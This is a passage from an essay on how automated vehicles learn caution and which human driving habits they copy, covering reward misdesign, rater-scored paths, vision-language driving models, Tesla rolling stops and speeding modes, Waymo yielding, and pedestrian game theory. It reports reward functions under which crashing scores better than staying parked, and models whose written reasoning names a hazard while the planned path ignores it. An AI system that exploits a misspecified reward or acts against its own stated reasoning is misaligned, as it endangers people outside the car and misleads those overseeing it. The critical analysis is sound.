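A simulator could teach anticipatory caution directly if children sometimes ran out from behind parked cars and the policy received only what its sensors could detect. The policy would then learn to slow down before its sensors could detect whether a child was there, even if no human in the recordings had done so. The simulated children would have to run out about as often as real ones do, because if one appeared behind every tenth van, the policy would learn to drive very slowly past every parked van.

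### When the reward makes risky driving optimal

The policy also needs a reward function that makes slowing worthwhile. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked published reward functions by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate this way scored the crash higher.

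For example, suppose a policy earns 1 point for a completed trip, half a point for half a trip, and nothing for staying parked, and loses C points for a crash. A trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 0.5 − C, so if C is less than 0.5, the policy scores higher by crashing halfway than by staying parked.

A larger penalty can still be far too small. Let p be the chance of completing a trip safely. Driving is worth as much as staying parked when

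p × 1 + (1 − p) × (0.5 − C) = 0

which gives p/(1 − p) = C − 0.5. That is the number of safe trips for each crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash, the car covers C trip lengths per crash. With a penalty of 10 points and trips of 10 kilometres, the policy prefers driving to staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 100 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published functions. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still be rated acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less. Researchers may also have kept the penalties low on purpose, because a policy penalized heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start with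 a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves.

The penalty must be much larger for the parked van, because the danger there is much rarer. In the earlier example of 100 metres of parked cars, slowing from 40 to 20 km/h added 9 seconds and prevented a collision that would otherwise happen on one pass in 10,000 at school drop-off. Slowing down increases the total reward only if the penalty for a collision exceeds that for 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, of delay. On an ordinary afternoon, when the chance of a collision is one in a million, the threshold rises to 2,500 hours. If a developer set the penalty at one hour, the resulting policy would pass the school at 40 km/h, because doing so would maximise its reward.

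The penalty should also depend on impact speed. If every collision carries the same penalty, slowing from 40 to 30 km/h loses 3 seconds without reducing the penalty, because the car would still hit the child, though at a lower speed.

Some developers add rewards for habits that usually go with good driving, such as not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues warn that these can backfire, since a penalty for changing lanes makes the car less likely to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian. They recommend rewarding outcomes instead, and suggest expressing every outcome in money so that designers have to state their trade-offs. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. All eight research groups that described their method to Knox and colleagues had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked right. Few people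 would endorse the resulting numbers if they saw the trade-offs they implied.

### Asking people to rate possible paths

Developers can get closer to the driving people endorse by asking them to judge driving they didn't do themselves. Xu and colleagues collected 4,021 difficult 20-second segments. For some of these, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for being unsafe, unlawful or slow to react, and 1 for braking unnecessarily or too conservatively or for being inefficient. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.

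Among 19 submissions to a public competition, these ratings agreed only mildly with the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. Poutine, the best of the systems described in detail, used the raters' scores as its reward in reinforcement learning and scored 7.99. AutoVLA, a similar system that used distance from the recorded path, scored 7.56. This suggests that a policy trained on raters' judgements will get higher ratings than one trained on recordings, though the two systems also learned from different data.

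The segments include vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians who cross where something blocks the view and cyclists who lose control. But raters score the paths only after the hazard is visible and the recorded vehicle has begun to respond, so they judge the reaction and not the speed at which the car arrived. In one published example, a predicted path loses points because it is much slower than the preferred one as a cyclist approaches from the left.

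The scoring formula also has trouble detecting modest caution. A predicted path gets full marks if it is close enough to the best-rated one after 3 and 5 seconds. A car that starts at 40 km/h can be up to 7.2 metres behind after 5 seconds. If it slows steadily to 30 km/h over those 5 seconds, it stays within that limit, so it can get the same score as a car that stays at 40 km/h.

The same marking scheme would be biased on the approach to a parked van, because raters can see what happened next. If nobody came out, slowing down looks like unnecessary braking and loses a point. If a child did come out, failing to slow loses at least 2. With a 2-point deduction, slowing scores better on average only if a child appears more than one time in three. Even if failing to slow lost all 10 points, a child would have to appear more than one time in 11. At school drop-off, a chance of one in 10,000 was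 enough to justify driving at 20 km/h. Developers could avoid this bias by hiding the outcome from the raters and telling them how often children run out on that kind of street.

Developers would still have to check what a policy learns from people's preferences. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which rewards learned from such preferences depended on the wrong cue, even with many comparisons. Even if raters consistently prefer slow paths near schools, the learned reward may favour slowing for speed humps instead.

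### Models that put the hazard into words

Newer driving policies build on models trained on large amounts of images and text. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a path, and some of these models first write out their reasoning, such as "a pedestrian is crossing, so I should stop". Their training text includes a lot about how people think drivers should behave, such as advice to watch for children near parked cars. In principle, the models could apply that advice even on a street where few drivers follow it.

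So far, a driving model's stated reasoning often doesn't match the path it plans. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited real camera recordings to put a pedestrian or a stationary car in the vehicle's path, at a point it would have reached in half a second to two seconds. They compared each model's planned path with and without the addition. When a pedestrian was crossing, four of the six models produced safe plans less than one percentage point more often than if they had ignored the person. The best result for a pedestrian came from Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning, when a person stood two seconds ahead in scenes like those it had trained on. Even then, 62 per cent of its plans were unsafe. The model generally recognised the pedestrians in its reasoning, but most of its planned paths did not avoid them.

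Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked for the cause in the same model, using stationary obstacles in simulation. About 58 per cent of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle, although the researchers could detect it almost perfectly in the model's internal representation of the scene. The planned speed mostly followed the car's past speed. Removing that history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of the model's written explanations calling for a stop from 10 to 99 per cent, but changed the planned distance by only 41 centimetres.

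This is a modern version of the stop-sign problem from 2018. Cercola and colleagues point out that ordinary recordings rarely show a moving car having to brake for something stationary in its path, because human drivers usually avoid getting into that position. Past speed therefore predicts future speed very well in the recordings, but relying on it is dangerous outside a school, where an automated car that arrives at 50 km/h will tend to plan to continue at that speed.

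Both groups improved the driving. Cercola and colleagues left the model unchanged but steered each planned path away from the obstacle as the model generated it. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58 to 14.5 per cent. Theodoridis and colleagues used edited scenes to briefly retrain the part of another model that produces the path. That model learned to brake much harder, including for unfamiliar objects and in unedited recordings, with little effect on its ordinary driving. All the models were research models, so their failures are weak evidence about the software in commercial robotaxis.

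These tests used people and objects in plain view. Work on hidden hazards has mostly concentrated on models' verbal output. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) trains a model to use a visible clue to infer a hazard that is not yet visible, then produce a driving suggestion and a simple command. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) uses still images of roads in Bangladesh to test whether models can distinguish latent from immediate hazards and recommend a defensive response. A correct answer on that test is evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, but a model that fails to brake for a pedestrian it has just described may well fail to slow for one it has only inferred.

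Developers could adapt the edited scenes to close that gap. They could take a recording of an empty street, add a row of parked cars and children on the pavement, and pair it with a path on which the vehicle slows to 20 km/h even though nobody steps out. They would also need scenes with the same parked cars beside a road where nobody walks, paired with a path on which the vehicle keeps its speed, so that the policy didn't learn to slow for parked cars alone. Someone would have to choose the 20 km/h figure, because averaging the recordings would not produce it.

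## Which human habits should an automated vehicle not copy?

Recordings of ordinary traffic include people driving above the speed limit, rolling through stop signs, ignoring pedestrians at crossings and squeezing past cyclists. A policy trained to imitate these drivers can learn all of these habits along with good lane keeping. Developers have also deliberately programmed some of them into their software.

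To decide whether an automated vehicle should copy a human habit, we can ask who gains from it, who bears the added risk, and whether the person exposed could accept that risk if they knew how large it was and what benefit it brought. This test combines the earlier arguments about sharing risk fairly and about what drivers would endorse on reflection. It is more useful than asking only whether the habit breaks a traffic rule, because most people would want a car to cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree.

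An adult who both walks and drives might accept slightly more danger on foot in return for faster car trips. Children and adults without cars get much less in return, so a driving habit that mainly endangers them needs a stronger justification.

### Speeding with the flow

The usual argument for keeping up with speeding traffic is that a car that keeps to the speed limit holds people up and gets overtaken more often. Its passengers also arrive slightly later. Driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves 12 seconds per kilometre of clear road, and in a town the car may lose that time at the next red light.

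Most of the added risk from driving faster in a town falls on people outside the car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 17 metres ahead of an automated car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car stops just short. From 60 km/h, it hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h, close to the speed at which the IIHS puts the risk of serious injury at 18 per cent. There seems little reason for the pedestrian to accept that risk to save someone else 12 seconds. Driving faster is fairer on a motorway, because nearly everyone exposed to the higher speeds also arrives sooner.

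Tesla has left part of this choice to its customers. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it, so a car using it is assisted, not automated. In October 2025, some drivers reported on social media that the software's "Mad Max" mode could exceed posted speed limits. Shepardson (2025) reports in *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* that Tesla had reposted a description recommending the mode to anyone running late. NHTSA asked the company for information and said that the driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

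On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, break the speed limit in active school zones with the automated driving system engaged. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as the petitioner's evidence, and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, so the claim remains an allegation. If it is true, the speeding adds risk and saves very little time. Driving at 25 mph instead of 20 through a 200-metre school zone saves about four and a half seconds.

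### Rolling through stop signs

Americans call slowing down at a stop sign without stopping a "California roll". In an NPR report carried by Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2022), Mo Elshenawy, an engineering executive at General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, said that automated cars would never get angry or tired or "do a California roll on a stop sign". A few months earlier, Tesla had recalled software that was designed to do this.

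Tesla introduced the "rolling stop" in October 2020, in a test version of FSD. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which covers 53,822 cars. The feature worked only at all-way stops, where traffic from every direction has to stop, and only if the driver had switched it on. The car could then go through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), provided that:

- the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
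- the car had a good enough view as it approached;
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise it came to a complete stop. This was more careful than the human habit, since a person who rolls through a stop sign may not have looked properly. At 9 km/h, a car that responds in 0.2 seconds also needs less than a metre to stop. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, but in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, it decided to disable the feature through a software update.

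The weakness was that the car also skipped the stop when the software failed to detect someone who was there. A full stop gives the software and the supervising driver another second or two to notice a person they have missed. It also lets a pedestrian check that the car has stopped before stepping into the road.

The lack of known injuries is only limited evidence that rolling stops are safe enough. Rolling through saves about 2 seconds compared with braking and accelerating at 2 m/s² and stopping for a moment. At the earlier exchange rate of 10,000 hours of delay per serious injury, that saving is worthwhile only if each rolling stop adds less than a 1 in 18 million risk of serious injury. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, Tesla would have needed about 54 million rolling stops without a serious injury, or roughly 1,000 for each car in the recall. The cars may have made far fewer,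 because the feature was optional and first went to a small group of testers.

A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, again partly over stop signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers how long FSD stayed still at some stop signs, particularly when the junction was clear. It also covers driving through yellow lights that were about to change, going straight on from turn-only lanes, and adjusting speed where the limit varied. The speed adjustment depended partly on an offset that the driver could set. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall, and again knew of no injuries.

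### Mistakes that are not habits

The later reports about FSD are more serious, but most don't look like copied habits. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using the software. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light. Other reports describe cars moving into oncoming lanes. According to EVMagz, the count later rose to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media.

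Human drivers run red lights, but they rarely stop at one and then drive on while it is still red, as some of these cars appear to have done. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests the software was misreading something there. Human drivers also rarely turn into an oncoming lane on purpose. NHTSA is mainly examining whether drivers get enough warning and time to intervene, and appears not to have published a conclusion. In a separate inquiry into how FSD performs in poor visibility, NHTSA lists nine crashes, one fatal, and has moved from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis.

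Developers have to correct mistakes and habits differently. Better perception might stop a car from misreading a red light, but it wouldn't stop a car from rolling through a stop sign it had identified correctly. Tesla could remove the rolling stop with one update because its engineers had built it as a separate function. If the software had learned the habit from recordings, there would have been no function to switch off, and Tesla would have had to retrain the policy or add a rule to override it.

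### Failing to yield at crossings

In late 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested whether Waymo's cars would stop for him at a marked crossing on his own street in San Francisco. He stepped onto the crossing, looked at the approaching car and waited. In one week he recorded more than a dozen cars that didn't stop (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*).

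A dozen failures at one crossing are too many to dismiss as a freak error. But the count doesn't give a failure rate, and only a comparison with human drivers at the same crossing could show whether the robotaxis did worse. SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026) describes a CNN investigation whose allegations also include failing to yield to pedestrians. The investigation drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos of hundreds of incidents of various kinds.

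Fowler's pause may have contributed to the result. A pedestrian who takes a step and then waits is hard to distinguish from one who is letting the car go first. Where drivers seldom stop, sensible people hesitate at the kerb, so recordings from those streets will show many pedestrians waiting while a car drives past. A policy trained on those recordings would learn that it needn't stop for someone who hesitates, even though the pedestrians hesitated because drivers seldom stop.

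Waymo then made its cars less deferential. Katherine Bindley, who covered the change for the Wall Street Journal, described it in an NPR interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (WRVO, 2025). When a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo used to always let the other car go. By late 2025 it was more likely to take its turn. People had also seen Waymos change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn.

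The company told Bindley that it had deliberately made the cars "confidently assertive", because a car that is too passive can disrupt traffic. It denied intending to make them bend the rules. So the missing signals and the U-turn may be faults unrelated to the change. We can't tell from a handful of sightings how common they were.

Waymo's explanation is convincing for the four-way stop. A robotaxi that arrived first has priority, and going promptly saves time for its passenger and the drivers behind it. The other driver is stopped or moving slowly, inside a car that protects them. Most drivers could accept a robotaxi doing this. Changing lanes without signalling fails the test because it saves no time and gives a cyclist alongside no warning.

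Assertiveness is more dangerous toward pedestrians than toward other drivers. Two drivers who both go at a four-way stop will probably dent their cars, but a pedestrian who doesn't give way to a moving car may be killed, so the pedestrian will nearly always give way. A car that brakes from 40 km/h to a stop and then returns to that speed, both at 2 m/s², loses 5.6 seconds, plus the time the pedestrian takes to get clear. A lone car could therefore reduce the combined delay to passenger and pedestrian by going first. But the pedestrian has priority, and may have to wait for a whole stream of cars if every driver reasons this way. Developers who want a more confident car should therefore make it more assertive only toward other vehicles.

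Waymo also told Bindley that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. That figure is relevant to overall safety but not to Fowler's complaint, because crash figures don't count pedestrians who wait for a robotaxi to go past.

### Yielding to some people more than others

At many crossings, drivers in practice decide for themselves whether to stop, which leaves room for prejudice. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers at one crossing stop for 60 per cent of white pedestrians and 45 per cent of Black pedestrians. A driving policy trained on their behaviour could reproduce the inequality or make it worse.

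| | Stops for white pedestrians | Stops for Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the recordings | 60% | 45% |
| Policy that copies drivers in proportion | 60% | 45% |
| Policy that takes the most common action and can detect skin colour | 100% | 0% |
| Policy that takes the most common action and has no information linked to race | 100% | 100% |

The third row is the worst because copying the most common action for each group turns a 15-point difference into always stopping for one group and never for the other. This can happen even if nobody labels the pedestrians by race, because training can use skin colour in the camera images if it helps the policy predict what drivers did.

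Some policies receive other road users as plain boxes, which removes skin colour from the input, but these policies can still learn to treat Black pedestrians worse. If Black pedestrians mostly use certain crossings, a policy that has location data can learn to stop less often there. People whom drivers often ignore may also stand further back from the kerb, and the policy can learn to drive past anyone who does.

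Even the result in the fourth row depends on what the recorded drivers happened to do. If they had stopped for 45 per cent of white pedestrians and 30 per cent of Black pedestrians, the same policy would never stop for either group, which would be equal treatment but wouldn't help pedestrians. It would be better to require the car to yield to everyone with priority, whatever the recorded drivers did.

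Developers should still test the result, because the software that predicts whether someone wants to cross may have been trained on the same recordings. They could send pedestrians of different races to the same crossing, in similar clothes and with the same way of stepping out. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15-point difference in how often the car stops, they would need about 170 crossings by each group. A difference of that size can nearly double a pedestrian's wait. If cars arrive five seconds apart and each driver decides independently, someone for whom 60 per cent of drivers stop waits 3.3 seconds on average for a driver who will. At 45 per cent, the average wait is 6.1 seconds. Smaller differences also matter to the people affected, but detecting them takes far more crossings.

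### Passing cyclists closely

Most close passes end without a collision, so in a recording they look like successful overtakes with no delay. The recording doesn't show how frightened the cyclist was or what would have happened if the cyclist had wobbled.

In the earlier example of a cyclist in a narrow lane beside a solid line, a car that squeezed past inside the lane left a gap of half a metre and avoided a 38-second wait. Suppose half the drivers in a set of recordings do that, and the other half cross the line to leave 1.5 metres. A policy that learns the average will pass at 1 metre with half a metre of the car over the line, which is illegal and still too close to the cyclist.

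The passenger gains the 38 seconds, but the cyclist bears almost all the risk. A cyclist who drifts sideways at 1 metre per second crosses a half-metre gap in half a second, while a car overtaking at 50 km/h is alongside for 0.7 seconds. Even a machine with very quick reactions could do little to prevent a collision in that time. Cyclists would probably not agree to this, and drivers who pass that closely would probably object if someone did it to their children.

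### When bending a rule helps the person at risk

Crossing the line to give the cyclist the full gap is the best case for copying a human habit that breaks a rule. The passenger still saves 38 seconds, and the cyclist gets enough room and no longer has a car following behind. Only an oncoming driver might object, and whether that objection is reasonable depends on how far ahead the car's sensors can detect traffic.

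Suppose the car is already doing 50 km/h and the cyclist is riding at 18 km/h. The car crosses the line 10 metres behind the cyclist and returns to its lane 10 metres in front, spending about 3 seconds over the line and covering 41 metres. An oncoming car at 50 km/h would cover another 41 metres in that time, so the road has to be clear for at least 82 metres, or 107 metres if the oncoming car might be doing 80 km/h. A cautious developer would want perhaps twice that. On a straight, empty road the car may have that much clear road, and the added risk would be tiny.

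The strongest objection is that road authorities often paint a solid line because drivers there can't see far enough. A dip that hides an oncoming car may look like clear road to both a person and a sensor. The planner would therefore have to confirm that the vehicle's sensors can see the whole road surface, and wait if they can't.

A driver who crosses the centre line to pass a cyclist makes a single judgement and answers for it, but a company that programs the manoeuvre decides for every cyclist and oncoming driver its fleet will meet, and a misjudged distance will recur on every similar road. It would be better for lawmakers to write the exception into the rules, as Britain has done for overtaking slow cyclists, because everyone exposed to the risk could then at least argue about the conditions. Until lawmakers do so, the car should wait behind the cyclist.

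Bending a rule to get past an obstruction is easier to defend. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the car can drive round it at walking pace, whereas waiting may block the road for hours.

### What passengers want

There is also a commercial reason to copy human habits, since passengers may dislike a car that drives more cautiously than they would. The evidence on what customers want is mixed. Tesla evidently expects some drivers to want its Mad Max mode. But some of the people Bindley spoke to said they preferred a Waymo because they didn't have to worry about it being distracted, which is a reason to want a car that drives better than people do.

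People who ask for a car that drives as they do may also be mistaken about how they drive, as the Auckland drivers seem to have been about slowing down for children. A car that copied how those drivers were recorded driving might pass children much faster than the drivers expected.

A passenger is also poorly placed to judge some of these habits, because the ride may feel smooth even when the car passes half a metre from a cyclist. Passengers can reasonably choose how gently the car accelerates or whether it takes a quieter route, since they live with the result, but the gap left for a cyclist and the speed past a school mainly affect people outside the car. Tesla let drivers adjust both the rolling stop and the speed offset, so the person who saved the time also decided how much risk other people would bear.

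## When does caution do harm?

A car that avoids these bad habits can still cause trouble by being too timid. Critics of very cautious driving say such a car stops unnecessarily, brakes unexpectedly, and holds up drivers who then take risks to get past. Pedestrians may also learn that they can walk out in front of it whenever they like.

"Cautious" driving can mean approaching slowly, hesitating or braking suddenly. A car that approaches slowly passes a school at 20 km/h and keeps moving. A hesitant car stops, creeps forward and stops again. Sudden braking often comes from a lack of caution, because a car that passes the school at 50 km/h has to brake much harder when a child appears. Most of the evidence of harm concerns hesitation and sudden braking, not low approach speed.

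### The freezing robot problem

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described an extreme form of hesitation in 2010 and called it the freezing robot problem. A planner looks for a path that keeps the robot clear of everyone nearby. In a dense enough crowd, it classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours where a person would get through.

One cause is that predictions become less precise the further ahead they are made. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot, 4 metres apart, and the planner's estimate of each person's sideways speed could be off by up to 0.5 m/s. After 4 seconds, each person could be up to 2 metres to either side of their predicted position. These ranges meet in the middle, so the planner treats the gap as closed.

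Better predictions help in a thin crowd, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that even perfect predictions are not enough in a dense one. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, however accurately the planner predicts their paths. They would probably move apart for the robot, but a planner that predicts each person separately leaves out the robot's effect on them. In one run in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

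Trautman's remedy was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, giving more weight to combinations in which they all make a little room. He recorded 488 runs in the cafeteria at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

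A robot can have the same problem without stopping completely. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, give the example of a car that creeps across an intersection. They cite experiments in which performance was already three times worse at densities well below the one at which robots froze. They think the planner misjudges how willing people are to make room. For example, a robot that doesn't expect a pedestrian to make room will dodge needlessly in a doorway wide enough for both.

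Car developers can use only part of this remedy. A car that wrongly predicts that a child will step aside may kill the child, whereas the same mistake by a cafeteria robot may bruise a shin. Relying on cooperation is more reasonable when an adult has clearly seen the car. Driving slowly is different from freezing, which happens when the planner rejects every path that isn't certain to be clear. The worst-case planner that almost stopped beside the camper vans had this problem, but a planner that sets a speed of 20 km/h based on estimated risk does not.

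### Millard-Ball's crossing game

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would exploit cars that always give way. He compared crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

The table illustrates his argument with invented numbers. Each cell gives the losses in seconds, first to the pedestrian and then to the car's side. A collision counts as a loss of 10 million seconds to each.

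| | Car keeps going | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 5, 0 | 5, 8 |
| Pedestrian crosses | 10 million, 10 million | 0, 8 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. Either the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going, or the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first, and gets its preference if the other side believes it won't back down.

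Drivers usually go first on today's streets, partly because some of them are drunk or distracted. If q is the chance that the car will keep going, a pedestrian loses q × 10 million seconds on average by crossing and 5 seconds by waiting. Crossing is worthwhile only if q is below 1 in 2 million, and few people can be that sure a stranger will stop. If an automated car always gives way and has room to stop, q is zero, so the pedestrian crosses every time and the car loses 8 seconds.

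Human drivers differ less from automated vehicles in practice, because a pedestrian who sees a car slowing down already has good reason to think it will stop. People can also get human drivers to yield by moving first. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a Norwegian model of a zebra crossing in which the cyclist moves first, and the model predicts that the cyclist will ride across and the driver will yield.

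In Michieli and Badia's own version, the result depends heavily on the scoring. They gave an automated car more points for stopping than for going, even when the cyclist waited, so the car always stopped and the cyclist always rode. When they added a fine of 15 points for crossing, raised the score for waiting from 3 to 15, and adjusted the other scores, the cyclist waited and the car went first. The fine alone would not have been enough, because riding in front of a car that was sure to stop would still have earned 5 points, against 3 for waiting. The model also assumes that punishment is certain, so a city that hoped to deter people with fines would have to catch them almost every time.

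### Do people push in?

There is little evidence from real streets on whether pedestrians take advantage of automated cars' caution. Millard-Ball had not tried stepping in front of one himself when he spoke to UC Santa Cruz's magazine for *driving change*. The premise that automated cars always yield is also doubtful, since more than a dozen Waymo cars failed to stop for Geoffrey Fowler at his local crossing.

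*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports a controlled test with a small real vehicle. The vehicle's software used "sequential chicken", a model proposed in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018). At each step, the car and the pedestrian each choose to go slow or fast. Both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always at least a small chance that the car won't. If only one slows, the other goes first. If both slow, they choose again at closer range, like two people trying to pass each other in a corridor.

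Each of 27 volunteers crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to take small steps to keep them slow too. The experimenter told them that the car, like a human driver, would either let them pass or try to go first. The pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts. This percentage is weak evidence of how often people would push in, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which tended to even out the results.

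The three emergency stops are more informative. A person riding in the vehicle held a switch that cut the power when released. All three pedestrians said they had been deliberately testing this person and would not have been so aggressive without the safeguard. Their behaviour fits Millard-Ball's prediction, but these were only three of 540 crossings, and the vehicle was moving far below walking pace.

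Soni and Fox favour cars that sometimes refuse to yield, because the threat stops pedestrians from always going first. The threat need not be one of injury. Their volunteers behaved as if contact were only about as bad as a 3-second delay, possibly because they were avoiding the discomfort of having a vehicle so close.

A threat of actual collision would be hard to defend. With the numbers in the payoff table, a calculating pedestrian would wait even if the car refused to give way only once in 2 million encounters. But if a fleet had a million such encounters a day, and the pedestrian stepped out regardless in 1 per cent of them, its cars would deliberately drive at someone about once every 200 days. The victims would include small children who know nothing about the threat.

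*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes a similar point with a father and daughter about to cross. The car does best to keep its speed if they are certain to wait, but even a small chance that they will cross makes the expected result much worse. A planner therefore shouldn't keep the car's speed just because a sensible person would wait.

### Is pedestrian supremacy a harm?

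If Millard-Ball is right, car trips in dense cities will become slower, and some people will walk or cycle instead. The Register (2016) reported this as a reason automated cars might be less desirable in cities than human-driven ones. The same result would benefit people who walk to work.

The delay depends mainly on how many people cross. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 5 seconds to cross a road 7 metres wide. If pedestrians arrive at random at one crossing place and never wait, nobody is in the road for a fraction e^(−5r) of the time, where r is the average number arriving per second.

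| Pedestrians arriving, on average | Share of time when the road is clear |
|---|---|
| One a minute | 92% |
| One every 5 seconds | 37% |
| One every 2 seconds | 8% |

Cars could use only part of the time when the road is clear, since many of the gaps would be too short. Traffic would hardly slow down on a quiet residential street but could almost stop on a busy shopping street. Many people would welcome fewer cars on a shopping street, but the delay would also affect bus passengers and disabled people who can't walk far.

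Much would depend on how the city reacted. Millard-Ball suggests that it could keep traffic moving by removing crossings, putting up fences and punishing jaywalking, all of which would make life worse for pedestrians. Or it could create more pedestrian streets and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the area.

Pedestrians could also become overconfident. Someone used to robotaxis might step in front of a human driver, or step out too close to an automated car for it to stop. A low approach speed helps with the second mistake because it shortens the period in which the car is too close to stop. Pedestrians could also exploit a car that approached quickly and always stopped in time, so their advantage does not come from the car driving slowly.

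### What people expect and what they think is right

A different argument for driving like a human is that other people plan around what drivers usually do. Drivers choose their following distance based partly on how likely the car ahead is to brake, and pedestrians decide when to cross partly by watching whether a car is slowing. Unusual driving can therefore be dangerous even if it would be safe on an empty road.

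Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, developed this idea into a framework called Drivership. Four of the seven main authors worked at Waymo, so it is partly a company's proposal for how to judge its own cars. The framework distinguishes "empirical expectations", beliefs about what drivers will do, from "normative expectations", beliefs about what they ought to do. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* gives the example of drunk driving, since we expect some drivers to be drunk but think they ought to be sober. The framework also includes "furtherance expectations", beliefs about what drivers could do to improve the road system.

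Fraade-Blanar and colleagues begin with the death of Henry Bliss in New York in 1899, the first recorded in a car crash in the United States. Bliss had just got off a streetcar when he was hit by a car that a parked truck had forced unusually close to the streetcar. The driver broke no traffic law, because the city had no traffic code yet, but the researchers note that one could argue he should have slowed down in case passengers stepped out. Streetcar drivers already called the place a "dangerous stretch".

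Drivers on the Auckland street passed children much faster than they said they would. On a street like that, the two kinds of expectation conflict. If an automated car slows as much as those drivers said they would, it meets the normative expectation but may surprise the driver behind.

According to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, conflicts typically start when someone does something that other road users don't expect. This seems to favour copying the average driver, but they base good driving on what society thinks drivers ought to do, within the limits of what is feasible. They also hold that good driving must be safe but need not be courteous. On that view, the car should slow down for the children even if the driver behind is annoyed. They don't specify by how much, and they acknowledge that people don't always agree on what drivers ought to do.

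Expectations also change with experience. If a robotaxi slows outside the same school every morning, drivers who regularly use that road will come to expect it. Hesitation is harder to get used to, because the car may stop one day and not the next in what looks like the same situation. When a car stops, creeps forward and stops again, a pedestrian can't tell whether it is giving way, and a cyclist behind it can't tell whether it is safe to pass. A car can avoid much of this confusion by slowing early and, once it has stopped to give way, staying stopped.

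### Do other drivers run into cautious cars?

Abrupt braking can cause a rear-end collision, but gradual slowing gives the driver behind more time to respond. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the one in front brakes to a stop. The driver behind responds after 1 second, or after 2.5 seconds if distracted, and then brakes at up to 7 m/s². The table gives the smallest gap that prevents a collision.

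| Braking by the car in front | Alert driver behind (1 s) | Distracted driver behind (2.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, 2 m/s² | 1.4 m | 8.8 m |
| Hard, 7 m/s² | 13.9 m | 34.7 m |

Gentle braking from 50 to 30 km/h takes about 31 metres, so a car that starts braking that far before the row of parked cars needs no sudden manoeuvre. If it stays at 50 km/h until a child appears, the driver behind is in much more danger. Anticipatory caution therefore reduces the need for the sudden braking that critics object to. Sometimes hard braking is still the only way to avoid hitting someone. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn that penalising drivers for it, as some insurers might, could discourage them from braking hard when they need to.

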